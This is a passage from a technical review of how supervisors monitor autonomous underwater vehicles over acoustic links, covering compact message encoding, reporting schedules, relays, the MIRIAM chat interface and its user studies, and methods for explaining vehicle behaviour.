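Cosimo and colleagues emphasise the gains at about a kilometre and call the differences at short range negligible, although the counts there fell by 39 and 43 packets. Four runs can't show whether depth caused these differences, because the vehicles also drifted and turned, and their modems worked better in some directions than others. The steep fall in packet counts with distance is much clearer. These were horizontal links in water about 100 metres deep, where echoes are a serious problem. The path between a deep vehicle and a ship directly above it usually has fewer echoes, but a supervisor still can't assume that any particular message will arrive.

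### How a number's range fixes its size

Acoustic modems send data in small frames, commonly of 32 bytes. Schneider and Schmidt point out in *Goby-Acomms version 2* that the Internet Protocol's header would take up at least 20 of those bytes. AUV engineers therefore wrote their own formats. The best known early one is the Compact Control Language (CCL), which Stokey, Freitag and Grund developed for WHOI's REMUS vehicles (*A Compact Control Language for AUV acoustic communication*, 2005). It is a fixed set of sensor reports and commands, including "Abort Now" and "Abort to Mission End", almost all of which take less than 32 bytes.

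CCL required programmers to write new code for every new message, and most fields had to fill whole bytes, so a value that needed 11 bits took up 16. *The Dynamic Compact Control Language* (Schneider and Schmidt, 2010) presents a successor, DCCL, that addresses both problems. The designer lists each field's minimum, maximum and precision in a file, and the software packs the values into the message. The vehicle and the ship both have the file before the dive, so the message doesn't have to include field names or units.

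For a field with *p* decimal places, Schneider (2013), in *Advances in Integrating Autonomy with Acoustic Communications for Intelligent Networks*, gives the size in bits as

⌈log₂((*max* − *min*) × 10^*p* + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The expression inside the logarithm is just the number of different values the field can take. A depth from 0 to 6,000 metres in whole metres has 6,001 possible values. Twelve bits can distinguish 4,096 values, which is too few, and 13 can distinguish 8,192, so the field takes 13 bits. Extending the range to 11,000 metres costs one more bit, and reporting tenths of a metre down to 6,000 costs three more. The sender subtracts the minimum and transmits the result in binary, so a depth of 4,212 metres becomes 1000001110100.

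The messages are smaller because the encoding uses known limits on the values. By Schneider and Schmidt's count, an example message with ten sets of depth, temperature and salinity readings takes 35 bytes, against 81 in a general-purpose format that can't use limits such as the ocean's salinity range of 25 to 40. Messages can be smaller still if the ship and vehicle run the same model of how the AUV moves, because the vehicle can then send only its departure from the predicted position. On 24,420 recorded positions, their best version of this method cut the size of the average position message by 52 per cent compared with ordinary DCCL fields.

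The limits on a field can also mislead the supervisor. WHOI's current coding library sizes its fields in much the same way and, according to its *Codec Reference*, clips integers that fall outside the range. An AUV sinking past 6,000 metres would keep reporting exactly 6,000, when the supervisor most needs the true depth. DCCL's optional fields reserve one extra code for missing or out-of-range readings, which the receiver reads as "no value". Here it would be better to raise the limit to 8,191 metres, which still fits in 13 bits.

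### A status report in 72 bits

The same formula gives the size of a complete status report. The message below is hypothetical and assumes a survey area 10 kilometres square, with positions measured from one corner.

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Distance east (x) | 0 to 10,000 m, in steps of 1 m | 14 |
| Distance north (y) | 0 to 10,000 m, in steps of 1 m | 14 |
| Depth | 0 to 6,000 m, in steps of 1 m | 13 |
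| Battery | 0 to 100 per cent | 7 |
| Current behaviour | up to 32 codes | 5 |
| Reason for it | up to 64 codes | 6 |
| Confidence in that reason | 4 levels | 2 |
| Minutes to next report | 0 to 1,440 (one day) | 11 |
| **Total** | | **72** |

The total is 9 bytes, about an eleventh of the 100 bytes in a 100-character sentence. A working message would also need a type number, which takes one or two bytes in DCCL, and the time of day to the second, which takes 17 bits. With a one-byte type number and DCCL's rounding to whole bytes, the report grows to 13 bytes.

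Two such reports fit in one 32-byte frame. The sentence needs four frames, and all four have to arrive. If 78 per cent of frames get through, as at 265 metres off La Spezia, the sentence gets through only 37 per cent of the time (0.78⁴), assuming losses are independent. The difference in sending time hardly matters on a fast, clean link, but the short report is far more likely to arrive when the link is poor.

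The reason and its confidence take up only 8 of the 72 bits. The vehicle can send a number and leave the ship's computer to look up the words:

*Depth 4,212 metres, battery 61 per cent. Holding position because the speed sensor has lost the seabed (fairly certain). Next report in 10 minutes.*

The wording can be improved without changing the vehicle. The ship can display a technical version for the pilot and a plain one for the survey's client, or translate the message into another language. Most of the work of explaining a decision is therefore in working out the reason on board the vehicle, which is a separate problem, and very little is in sending it.

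The method can only convey reasons that somebody foresaw. Designers should reserve codes for "unknown" and "other", or the software will have to send a wrong reason when no other code fits. The ship and vehicle also need the same table of codes. If an engineer renumbers the codes on only one side, the supervisor will read a well-formed but false message. The checksums in WHOI's *Codec Configurations* can detect damage in transit but not this mistake, so the message type or a version number has to identify the table. A code also leaves out details, such as the size of the obstacle the vehicle is avoiding, although a second message could supply them on request.

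Even with compact messages, a vehicle usually has more to send than the link can carry. Schneider's software gives each type of message a priority that rises with the time since that type was last sent, and lets the designer set an expiry time. A fault report can then go ahead of a batch of temperature readings without delaying the readings indefinitely. *Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) similarly recommends choosing data by its relevance to the task as well as compressing it. A supervisor will often find a change of behaviour and the reason for it more relevant than another position report that matches the plan.

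### What "continuous" communication can mean

No acoustic link gives a supervisor an unbroken view of a vehicle. Communication can still be continuous in a weaker sense if the supervisor always has a report recent enough for the decisions at hand and knows when to expect the next one.

Scheduled reports are the simplest way to arrange this. If a vehicle reports every *T* seconds and each report takes *d* seconds to arrive, the age of the supervisor's latest information rises from *d* to *T* + *d*, then drops back to *d* when the next report arrives. With a report every ten minutes from 6,000 metres, the information can be up to 604 seconds old, and the sound's travel time accounts for only 4 of those seconds. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second can cover about 900 metres in that time. If one report is lost, the wait between updates doubles. A display that shows "battery 61 per cent"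 should therefore also show how old that figure is.

The position becomes less certain with age in two ways. The vehicle's own estimate drifts, and the supervisor doesn't know where it has gone since it last reported. If the position was wrong by up to *e* metres at the time of the report and the vehicle can travel at *v* metres per second, then after *t* seconds it is somewhere within

*e* + *vt*

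metres of the reported point, leaving aside any push from currents. With an error of 50 metres and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, this radius is 950 metres after ten minutes. After an hour it is 5,450 metres, and the circle covers 93 square kilometres. A healthy vehicle will be much closer to its planned track, so a useful display would draw both the predicted position and the growing circle. The 72-bit message has no field for *e*, which is a real weakness. One extra byte could hold an error of up to 2,000 metres in steps of 10.

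Vehicles can also send an alert only when something happens. This is quicker than waiting for the next scheduled report and saves energy, since acoustic modems draw 10 to 100 watts while transmitting. But silence can then mean either that nothing happened or that a message was lost, as at level 9 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized Distributed Estimation with Event-triggered Communication and Packet Loss*, identify this as the main difficulty for sensor networks that report only events.

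A supervisor can infer more from an absence of alerts when the acoustic link is reliable. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that something worth an alert has happened in the past hour. If the link delivers 98 of every 100 alerts, an hour without one lowers that chance to 0.1 per cent, but if it delivers only 9, the chance is still 4.6 per cent.

Ouimet, Iglesias and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperative Robot Localization Using Event-triggered Estimation*, simulated robots that sent each other a measurement only if it differed enough from the expected value. A robot that received nothing could therefore infer that its partner's measurement was close to that value. With a perfect link, this inference gave better position estimates than ignoring the silence. When only 20 per cent of messages arrived, the robots treated lost messages as if they had never been sent. Their estimates became overconfident,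 and ignoring the silence worked better. A supervisor on a poor link makes the same mistake by assuming that silence means all is well.

Scheduled reports help here because a missing one is itself a sign. If a healthy vehicle's reports each arrive with probability *p*, the chance of missing *m* in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*m*.

If 78 per cent of reports arrive, the chance of losing three in a row by bad luck is about 1 per cent. If only 9 per cent arrive, it takes 49 missing reports in a row to bring the chance that low, or more than eight hours at ten-minute intervals. Real losses tend to cluster, for instance while a vehicle is behind a ridge, so long runs of missing reports are more likely than these figures imply. The team needs to measure how many reports arrive early in the dive, then agree how long a silence must last before anyone acts on it.

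The last field of the 72-bit message lets the vehicle change the agreed reporting interval. A vehicle about to go behind a ridge can announce that it will next report in 90 minutes, so that nobody starts a search after 30. If that message is lost, the ship's crew will still expect the old schedule, so the vehicle should repeat the message or wait for an acknowledgement before changing the interval. The agreement also needs a rule for whether an AUV that has received nothing from the ship for several hours should carry on or surface.

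### Relays and seabed nodes

A relay floating at the surface lets a supervisor follow a vehicle from beyond acoustic range. It receives the vehicle's messages by sound and passes them on by radio. In Robb and colleagues' trial in a Scottish loch, an uncrewed surface vehicle relayed messages this way to a control room on shore.

Relays can work over long distances. Schneider and Schmidt describe a case from June 2012 in which a research ship had to exchange messages with a sonar mooring, a stand-in for an AUV, that was out of acoustic range. The mooring sent its status by sound to a Wave Glider, a wave-driven surface vehicle, which forwarded it by satellite to a station on shore. The station stored the message until the ship collected it over another satellite link. The relay worked reliably for several days.

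Storing messages in a relay makes their age harder to judge. A report may arrive hours after the vehicle wrote it, so the supervisor needs to know when it was written. DCCL's 17-bit clock gives only the time of day and relies on the message arriving within half a day, so a report that waits longer in a relay can end up with the wrong date. A relay also adds possible causes of silence, since the surface vehicle, the satellite link or the shore station may have failed while the AUV is fine. The relay should send its own status reports so that the supervisor can tell which part of the chain has stopped working.

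At La Spezia, the relay was a surface buoy with a modem and a Wi-Fi link to the ship. An operator on board listened to the AUVs' traffic through the buoy and sent the command that started the change of depth. The Wi-Fi link restricted how far apart the team could place the vehicles, so the radio link can be the limiting part of a relay.

In 2025, the AUV maker ecoSUB Robotics and the acoustics company Sonardyne demonstrated seabed nodes that each hold a small AUV in a launch tube, according to Laursen (2026) in *Comms and Control*. A node can lie dormant for long periods until an acoustic signal wakes it. The AUV then swims out, and the node sends it position updates at ranges of up to 600 metres, which limits the drift in the AUV's estimate of its position.

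The companies showed the system again in June 2026 in a demonstration led by the University of Plymouth. Two AUVs from different makers navigated at the same time using only the seabed nodes. An uncrewed surface vessel tracked and controlled one of the AUVs, and visitors to an onshore operations centre watched the tracking data live. Laursen also describes a planned modem from Florida Atlantic University and the company Hydromea that would use sound for long-range commands and light for fast transfers at close range.

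Nodes of this kind suit a harbour or an offshore site that AUVs visit repeatedly. A node with a range of 600 metres covers at most 1.1 square kilometres, so the 10-kilometre square in the example would need at least 89 of them, and more if their circles overlap. A relay that follows the AUV makes more sense for a single survey of a remote trench.

### Missions that must stay silent

Some vehicles should not transmit even when the link is good. Anyone within range can hear an acoustic modem, so a naval AUV that reports its position to its own ship may also reveal it to an opponent. A scientific vehicle recording whales or other faint sounds would spoil the recording with its own messages.

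Submarine crews have long relied on one-way messages. The US Navy's extremely low frequency radio, shut down in 2004, could send to a submerged submarine but not receive from it. According to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Introduction to HF and Lower Frequencies*, the navy used it mainly for prearranged signals, or to call the submarine nearer the surface for a faster link. A ship can similarly send short coded commands to an AUV that can receive but not reply. The supervisor doesn't know whether an abort command has arrived until the vehicle surfaces, and may have to repeat it many times.

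The team can also agree on a few events that justify breaking the silence, such as a leak or a battery too low for the planned return. The Micro-Modem, WHOI's acoustic modem, can send a 13-bit packet, which has room for an alert with a 3-bit message type, a 6-bit reason and a 2-bit confidence level. Until an alert arrives, everything on the supervisor's screen is a prediction from the mission plan, and the display should label it as a prediction.

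## A chat interface for supervisors of underwater vehicles

Most software that presents a vehicle's messages to a supervisor on the ship draws the vehicle on a map and lists its readings in a table. In 2017, Heriot-Watt University and SeeByte, an Edinburgh company that makes software for AUVs, presented MIRIAM, a chat window to go beside such a display. Supervisors can type questions in plain English, and the system also posts alerts. Its developers tried to measure users' situation awareness, which few makers of similar systems have done.

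### From vehicle data to a typed reply

MIRIAM runs beside SeeTrack, SeeByte's map and status table. The vehicles run Neptune, the company's autonomy software, which can change the plan during a mission. If a current strengthens or a sensor detects a new object, a vehicle may leave its planned track to pursue a different objective, and the supervisor has to work out whether anything is wrong.

*MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version of the interface, which collects the mission plan, status data from Neptune and written mission reports in a database. When the supervisor types a question, a rule-based parser looks for keywords and patterns and converts the question into a formal query. The parser takes names from the mission plan, so it can recognise "auv1" without a programmer adding it. It can also handle follow-up questions, such as "What about vehicle1?"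 after a question about another vehicle's battery level.

In the 2018 version, an interaction manager then applies further rules to decide whether to give the information or ask for clarification. Finally, the program inserts the number into a template to produce a sentence such as "The battery level is 62 percent". The project's funders wanted standard phrases that conformed to operating procedures, and rules suit that purpose, but the parser can't handle wording that nobody anticipated.

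MIRIAM also posts messages unprompted, for example when a vehicle reaches an objective, develops a fault or runs low on battery. It pins critical alerts to the window so they stay visible as the conversation scrolls. For these events, it works like level 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer always informs the person.

*Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) gives a sample exchange between a supervisor and MIRIAM. The supervisor accepts the offer of an overview, which lists three objectives: one area to survey and two objects to revisit. MIRIAM then reports that the vehicle is heading to the survey area and, at 15:44, that it has arrived. At 15:56 the supervisor asks for the estimated time of retrieval, and MIRIAM replies that it is 58 minutes. A few minutes later, an alert reports that the battery is below 50 per cent. The supervisor asks for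 a reminder to have maintenance check it, then asks about the survey and learns that it is 20 per cent complete.

Each reply is clear, but together they are inconsistent. The vehicle has taken 20 minutes to cover a fifth of the survey area, so at that pace it needs another 80, plus time to revisit two objects. But by the earlier estimate, retrieval is only about 50 minutes away. The figures may be illustrative, but they show a weakness of answering one question at a time. The supervisor gets the facts needed for perception but has to do most of the comprehension and projection alone.

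MIRIAM also replies quickly because it reads its own database and doesn't contact the vehicle. The chat window shows when the reply appeared, which can make an old figure look new.

### The 2018 study

Robb and colleagues tested MIRIAM on 16 SeeByte employees, 14 men and 2 women, who all worked on developing the existing interface. Each watched a SeeTrack recording of a simulated mission with the chat window beside it. The chat was live, but could draw only on events up to that moment in the recording. The mission ran at eight times normal speed to make the task harder and shorter.

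The experimenter paused the mission at set points to ask a total of eight questions aloud. The questions covered Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, from the vehicle's location to whether its battery would last until the recovery point. "Don't know" counted as wrong. After each answer, participants said whether they had got it from chat, SeeTrack or both.

| Measure | Mean | Lowest and highest |
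|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85.2% | 62.5% to 100% |
| Answers credited to chat, out of 8 | 6.3 | 4 to 8 |
| Answers credited to SeeTrack, out of 8 | 3.9 | 2 to 6 |
| Usability of chat and SeeTrack together, out of 100 | 75.6 | 47.5 to 97.5 |
| Satisfaction with the chat, from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 to 4.1 |

The two source counts add up to more than eight because an answer credited to both sources counts twice. On average, participants must have credited at least two answers to both. They still relied on chat significantly more than on the map and table they had helped to build.

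The study then asked whether people who used chat more also answered better. A questionnaire had measured how strongly each participant preferred to think in diagrams and spatial relations. Those with a strong preference used chat less (a correlation of −0.56) and scored lower (−0.51), so this preference could have made chat look more helpful than it was. Robb and colleagues removed its influence with a partial correlation. If *x* is the score, *y* is chat use and *z* is the spatial preference, the partial correlation is

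(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏*r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)),

where each *r* is the ordinary correlation between two of the measures. The result was 0.72 for chat and −0.58 for SeeTrack. Working backwards through the formula gives an ordinary correlation of about 0.80 between chat use and score, so the spatial preference explains only a little of the link.

### Whether chat improved situation awareness

Every participant in the study had chat, so we don't know whether they would have scored 85 per cent, more, or much less with SeeTrack alone. Robb and colleagues chose this design because experts were too scarce to divide into groups, and they call it an observational study. It can show that frequent chat users scored higher, but not that chat was the reason, because a more attentive participant might have both asked more questions and followed the mission better.

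The test questions may have favoured chat too, because some, such as "What is the total mission progress?", are the kind that MIRIAM answers directly. Robb and colleagues also describe participants as extracting information from the interface when asked, which suggests that the screens stayed visible during the pauses. If so, the score partly measures how well participants could look things up rather than what they already knew.

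The scores are also coarse, ranging from five to eight correct answers out of eight, so the correlation depends on differences of at most three answers. With 16 participants, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.72 runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9. The negative correlation for SeeTrack adds little evidence, because someone who takes more answers from chat will usually take fewer from the map.

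All the participants worked for a company that had helped to develop MIRIAM, and they may have wanted it to do well. But they also knew SeeTrack thoroughly, so their preference for chat is fairly good evidence that it is a quick way to find a fact. Robb and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may have contributed to this preference.

Later descriptions of the result are less careful. In their report on the loch trial, Robb and colleagues write that adding MIRIAM "has already been shown to improve situation awareness". Elsewhere in the paper, they write that its use is "associated with" better awareness, which is all the study supports. To show that MIRIAM caused an improvement, the experimenters would have had to randomly assign some people to use SeeTrack alone.

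### Unanswered questions and too many updates

MIRIAM answered 78.8 per cent of all queries appropriately. The figure rises to 84.0 per cent if queries on subjects it didn't cover are excluded, and to 86.4 per cent if misspelled queries are excluded as well. The figure for all queries is closest to a supervisor's experience, since people at sea also mistype and ask about things the designers left out. For the participant with the worst results, about four queries in ten failed.

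The in-scope failures came from wordings that the parser didn't cover. One participant found it hard to rephrase a question once they had it in mind. Another asked what a "general electric fault" was, and MIRIAM could not explain it. The developers later added definitions and a way to answer some "why" questions.

Five participants praised the alerts and notifications, but two thought there was sometimes too much information. One of them found some fault alerts too wordy and some status updates too frequent, and suspected that the simulation's speed was the cause. At eight times normal speed, updates that should come five minutes apart arrive every 38 seconds, so the study doesn't show how many would be too many on a real dive. Others wanted sound for critical alarms, or a link between positions in the chat and points on the map.

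Eight participants liked how easily or quickly they could get information. One valued chat for confirming what SeeTrack showed, but this confirmation is weaker than it seems because both displays use the same vehicle data. If the vehicle's position estimate has drifted, the chat and the map will both give the same wrong position.

### What the simulator had hidden

Robb and colleagues also took MIRIAM to a sea loch at Fort William in Scotland, where they used it with a real vehicle for the first time. They spent six days there over about six weeks, testing first the modems, then the relay and finally the chat. A team in a small boat launched an IVER-3, an AUV about two metres long, to survey a patch of seabed. A Sonobot, a small uncrewed boat, relayed the AUV's acoustic messages over WiFi to a control room on shore, where an operator followed the mission on SeeTrack and asked MIRIAM questions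 about it. MIRIAM could only give information, so the operator had to use SeeTrack to start or abort the mission.

The chat worked, but the trial exposed two faults that simulation had hidden. First, the part of MIRIAM that finds vehicles relied on a constant WiFi connection, which the simulator provided but a real AUV loses when it dives. Second, the real vehicle's messages had a different format from the simulated ones. This affected the vehicle's GPS position, but the mission plan and objectives came through correctly.

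The second fault is more worrying because the template produces an equally fluent sentence whether the position was read correctly or misread. The supervisor has no reason to doubt the sentence unless the map or the ship's own position fix contradicts it.

Both faults are also relevant to the 16-person study, which used the same kind of simulation. Its database recorded every mission event and status update, so participants never had to judge whether a report was out of date or missing. Nobody measured situation awareness at the loch, so there is no evidence yet on how well MIRIAM supports a supervisor over a real acoustic link.

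### Controlled tests of voice and chat

Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2021) ran the kind of comparison that the MIRIAM study lacked. In *Can we talk?*, they tested whether an automated assistant that speaks would help people manage traffic from uncrewed aircraft. Their 24 participants, staff and students at Coventry University, used an abstract version of a radar screen. They had to clear coloured squares that drifted towards the centre before the squares collided or crossed a line. Each person did three ten-minute trials, one with the assistant silent, one with text messages and one with the same messages spoken aloud. Four groups of six worked with different amounts of automation.

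Participants cleared 13.74 targets a minute with the voice and 13.25 in silence, a gain of about 4 per cent. The rate with text fell in between. The analysis treated each minute of each trial as a separate case, giving 240 cases from 24 people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Twenty participants preferred the voice, and it made the assistant seem more like a teammate, but neither voice nor text lowered their workload.

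The freeze probes showed no overall difference in situation awareness. Participants left 70 per cent of the questions unanswered and got most of the rest wrong, so Bogg and colleagues consider the effect on awareness untested. They still suggest that awareness probably rose, because performance did and good awareness should lead to good performance. But this assumes the link between awareness and performance that the probes were meant to check. Participants could also have performed better by following the assistant's prompts without understanding the situation any more fully.

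In one group, the assistant recommended strategies and sometimes suggested pursuing high-scoring targets at greater risk. Participants followed 53 per cent of these risky suggestions when they appeared as text and 75 per cent when they were spoken. The group had only six people, so the exact figures mean little, but designers who add speech for urgent alerts should expect it to make both good and bad advice more persuasive.

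In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) assigned 134 industrial decision-makers to use either a conventional dashboard or a chat program built on a large language model, which is software trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. Everyone completed three increasingly complex manufacturing tasks.

| Task | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|
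| Simplest | 93.3% | 85.7% |
| Intermediate | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| Most complex | 47.0% | 50.2% |

The difference was statistically reliable only on the simplest task, not overall. Chat users reported less mental effort, but this advantage shrank after the first task. The hardest task always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. The data also stayed the same while people worked, whereas data from a vehicle would change. The results nevertheless fit the MIRIAM exchange. Chat is good for retrieving a single fact, but progress, battery and time remaining are easier to compare when all three are on the screen together.

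### When users confirm a misreading

A chat program can also misunderstand its user. Zaroukian, Bakdash and colleagues (2017), in *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, studied 161 people who walked around a building, read posters and typed what they had learned into a phone. The program restated each report in a simplified form of English, and the user accepted or rejected the restatement before it went into a database. When one user mistyped "silver" and reported that the zebra was in the "solver" room, the program proposed a new room called "solver". It also derived a sport called "does not play" from the sentence "Lion does not play sport".

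The participants sent 2,482 reports, and the program misread 184 of them. Users accepted 65 per cent of the misreadings in teams whose members shared a live display of everyone's progress, and 43 per cent in teams whose phones stayed offline until the end. An accepted error could spread, as when one user accidentally created an object called "eats" and the program then misread teammates' reports about who eats what.

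Zaroukian and colleagues suspect automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, because the program was right 92 per cent of the time. They also consider that users may not have known the simplified English well enough to spot the errors. The study can't separate these explanations, and the live display may have made people more trusting or just distracted them. The count probably misses some errors, because it includes only misreadings that contained a word the program didn't already have.

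A supervisor faces a similar risk whenever a program misreads a question and answers a different one. The reply "The battery level is 62 percent" doesn't name a vehicle, so if the parser matches "What about vehicle1?" to the wrong AUV, the supervisor can't detect the mistake from the reply. Replies should therefore name the vehicle, although the phone study suggests that many people will overlook the error even then.

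### What language models have changed

Language models avoid much of MIRIAM's trouble with wording because they can interpret sentences that no programmer wrote a rule for. They have also extended chat from reporting a vehicle's status to assigning its tasks. *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for inspecting ships' hulls. An operator can type "inspect the port side of the hull", and the model turns this into a structured task and later summarises the results. *AquaChat* (2025) applies a similar idea to the net pens of fish farms.

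There is still little evidence about the people who use such systems. Caissutti and colleagues conclude that their interface reduces the operator's mental load, but they tested the language part only in simulation and did not measure load. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with a background in drones or robots watched clips of drones carrying out tasks and gave their opinions of the control systems. This showed which system they preferred but did not test whether they could supervise a drone with it.

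Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) draw on sea trials at a NATO research centre in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*. In their experience, delays at sea often come from working out what state the vehicle is in and why. Suppose an AUV's acoustic link gets worse, its speed sensor loses the seabed now and then, and an onboard program restarts. Each problem is manageable, but the operator has to find out which came first and whether it caused the others. A language model could draft a timeline from the logs and rank the likely causes. A model on board could also help choose which information is worth sending over the slow link.

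Celi and colleagues want language models only to advise, because the models can invent facts and reason poorly about cause and time, especially when reports arrive late or out of order. A rule-based program without an answer can usually only report that it has none, but a language model may produce a plausible one. The researchers propose judging these tools by how quickly people diagnose faults, how hard they have to work and how good their decisions are.

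A system called AURA follows this advisory approach for remotely operated vehicles, which are underwater robots on a cable. Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics*, run a simulated copy of the vehicle alongside the real one, with the same commands. AURA raises an alarm when the readings depart from the expected values by much more than they normally vary. For a single reading *x* with a normal mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the measure is

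((*x* − *μ*) / *σ*)²,

and the full version also allows for readings that tend to change together. If the heading should be 2 degrees, normally varies by 5 and is actually 35, the measure is about 44, far above any sensible threshold. One language model describes the anomaly in words, and a larger one discusses possible causes with the operator but cannot act on the vehicle.

AURA stores each diagnosis that the operator confirms and retrieves it when a similar anomaly occurs. After a confirmed case of magnetic interference, it will mention interference the next time the heading is wrong. This saves time if the cause is the same. If a different fault produces the same symptom, the operator starts with a wrong suggestion that was right before, and the phone study shows that people readily confirm a wrong interpretation.

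Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, let language models check, plan and run a mission, with a structured store of facts about the vehicle to keep them accurate. In one test, the models judged whether a vehicle without a manipulator arm could map a structure and also test its anodes, the metal blocks that protect it from corrosion. The best of the three models correctly answered "partially" in all five runs with a list of the required capabilities, but in only two of five without it. Without the list, the models sometimes answered that the whole mission was possible. Even with the stored facts, only two of the best model's five plans for the combined mission would have succeeded, compared with all five for mapping alone. These were small tests of models that run on a laptop, and larger models would probably do better.

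The operator can approve or edit each action before the simulated vehicle carries it out, which is practical over a cable but not over a slow acoustic link. For an untethered AUV, the supervisor would have to do most of the checking before launch, when they can still catch problems such as a missing arm.

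## Methods for explaining why a vehicle acts as it does

An AUV that should be starting a survey spirals upward instead. It may be surfacing to fix its position by satellite, moving to a shallower depth for the next leg, or coming up because something has failed. The supervisor can't tell which from the depth reading alone, whether it appears on a map display or in a chat window. Researchers have tried to supply the reason using a decision tree built from an expert's commentary, a model trained to imitate the vehicle's choices, or a language model. Each of these methods can produce a plausible but wrong reason.

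### An expert's commentary as a decision tree

In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Laskov and colleagues (2018) describe how they enabled MIRIAM to answer "why" and "why not" questions. An expert watched recorded missions and explained aloud what the vehicle was doing and why. The researchers turned this commentary into a decision tree, a branching diagram that leads from an observed behaviour, such as spiralling up, to its possible reasons. When a supervisor asks a question, the program checks the branches against the mission's status and history and estimates how probable each reason is. It then uses a template to word the answer, with "high confidence" for a probability above 80 per cent, "medium" for 40 to 80 per cent and "low" for anything less.

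In a sample exchange, the supervisor asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. The program first gives two possible reasons, each with medium confidence: the vehicle is getting a GPS fix, or it is moving to a safe depth of 5 metres. When the supervisor asks again later, the program has more data and gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. In answer to a further question, it explains that getting a fix at the start of a survey improves the quality of the survey data.

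The three labels leave out a lot of information. Reasons with probabilities of 42 and 58 per cent are both labelled "medium", while three equally likely reasons would all be labelled "low", even if one of them must be right. Users also said informally that phrases such as "it is likely" might reduce their confidence in the system, though a supervisor with doubtful information arguably should be less confident.

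A more serious limit is that the probabilities cover only the reasons in the tree. Neither reason in the sample reply is a fault. If the expert never commented on a jammed fin, the tree has no branch for one, and when a fin jams, the program will divide the probability among ordinary reasons. Like a table of reason codes, the tree needs an entry for "unknown".

The method doesn't require access to the vehicle's software, so it can work with any AUV. The expert comes from the same group as the people who will use the explanations, and Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expect this to make the explanations fit the users' mental models. However, the tree contains what the expert believes about the vehicle, so the explanations will confirm any misconception that experts and supervisors share. A reason code that the vehicle's software sends when it changes behaviour would be better evidence, where the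 software can provide one.

The answer to a "why not" question tends to be a rule. In another sample exchange, the supervisor asks why the vehicle hasn't fixed its position for some time, and the reply is that it is not allowed to take GPS fixes during its transit to the next point. The supervisor can apply this rule to later transits, whereas the reason for one spiral may not help with the next. Such an explanation is contrastive because it compares what the vehicle did with what the person expected. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) applies the same idea to ships. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Lim and colleagues in which both "why" and "why not" explanations improved understanding, but only "why" explanations increased trust.

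### How many reasons, and in how much detail

The program has to decide how much of the tree to show. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) tested how much to show, using two terms from earlier research on song recommendations. Completeness is how many of the possible reasons an explanation includes, and soundness is how much detail it gives about each. "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix" has low soundness. Adding that the fix is at the start of the survey, to improve the data, gives the explanation high soundness.

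The 21 participants all worked with AUV software. The researchers divided them into three groups of seven, and each group saw one style of explanation. Everyone watched the same three mission videos with a chat beside them. After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the explanations had helped them understand how AUVs work and what these AUVs were doing. The understanding score below is the average of the two ratings.

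| Style of explanation | Understanding (1 to 7) | Worth reading (1 to 7) | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several brief reasons | 5.86 | 6.24 | 72.0% |
| Several detailed reasons | 5.31 | 5.76 | 76.7% |
| One detailed reason | 5.00 | 5.62 | 68.4% |

Explanations that gave several brief reasons scored significantly higher for understanding than the other two styles, which did not differ significantly from each other. The three styles did not differ significantly in trust or in whether the explanations were worth reading.

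These ratings measure how much people felt they had understood. Nobody asked the participants to predict the vehicle's next action or to tell a GPS fix from a fault, so the study didn't test whether they actually understood more. Before the videos, they had rated their knowledge of AUVs at more than 6 out of 7, which left little to learn. They may also have given high ratings to text that was easy to read. The study had no group without explanations. The analysis also pooled the three videos, so each group's 21 ratings came from only seven people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

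The advice to keep reasons brief may also apply only to specialists. In the song study, explanations with many reasons and full detail worked best, although the sample was too small for statistical tests. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that their participants already knew the details, but a survey client probably doesn't. Even among the specialists, the groups' ranking changed over time, and by the third video the group that saw one detailed reason gave the highest ratings for understanding how AUVs work.

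The main argument against giving a single reason comes from the second video, in which the most likely reason changed between the supervisor's first and second questions. Ratings of how well people understood what the vehicle was doing fell most in the group that had seen only one reason. The second answer seemed to them to contradict the first, while the other participants had seen both possibilities from the start.

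Suppose the program estimates a 55 per cent probability that the AUV is surfacing for a GPS fix and a 45 per cent probability that it is moving to a safe depth. If the program reports only the fix, it will be wrong 45 times in 100, and the supervisor may clear the water above the vehicle unnecessarily. When the AUV levels off at 5 metres and the answer changes, the supervisor can't tell whether the first answer was wrong or the vehicle has abandoned a fix. Believing the second, which is false, may distort the supervisor's mental model for the rest of the mission. With the label "medium confidence", the supervisor would know that there may be another explanation, but not what it is. Briefly listing both reasons would let the supervisor prepare for either.

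### A model trained to imitate the vehicle

Experts have to revise their decision tree whenever programmers add a behaviour to the vehicle. In *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022) proposed learning the tree from recorded missions instead. They were concerned that an AUV can appear to be misbehaving when it interrupts a transit to get a GPS fix and then carries on. An experienced supervisor can think of several reasons for this and a beginner perhaps none, and either might interrupt the mission unnecessarily.

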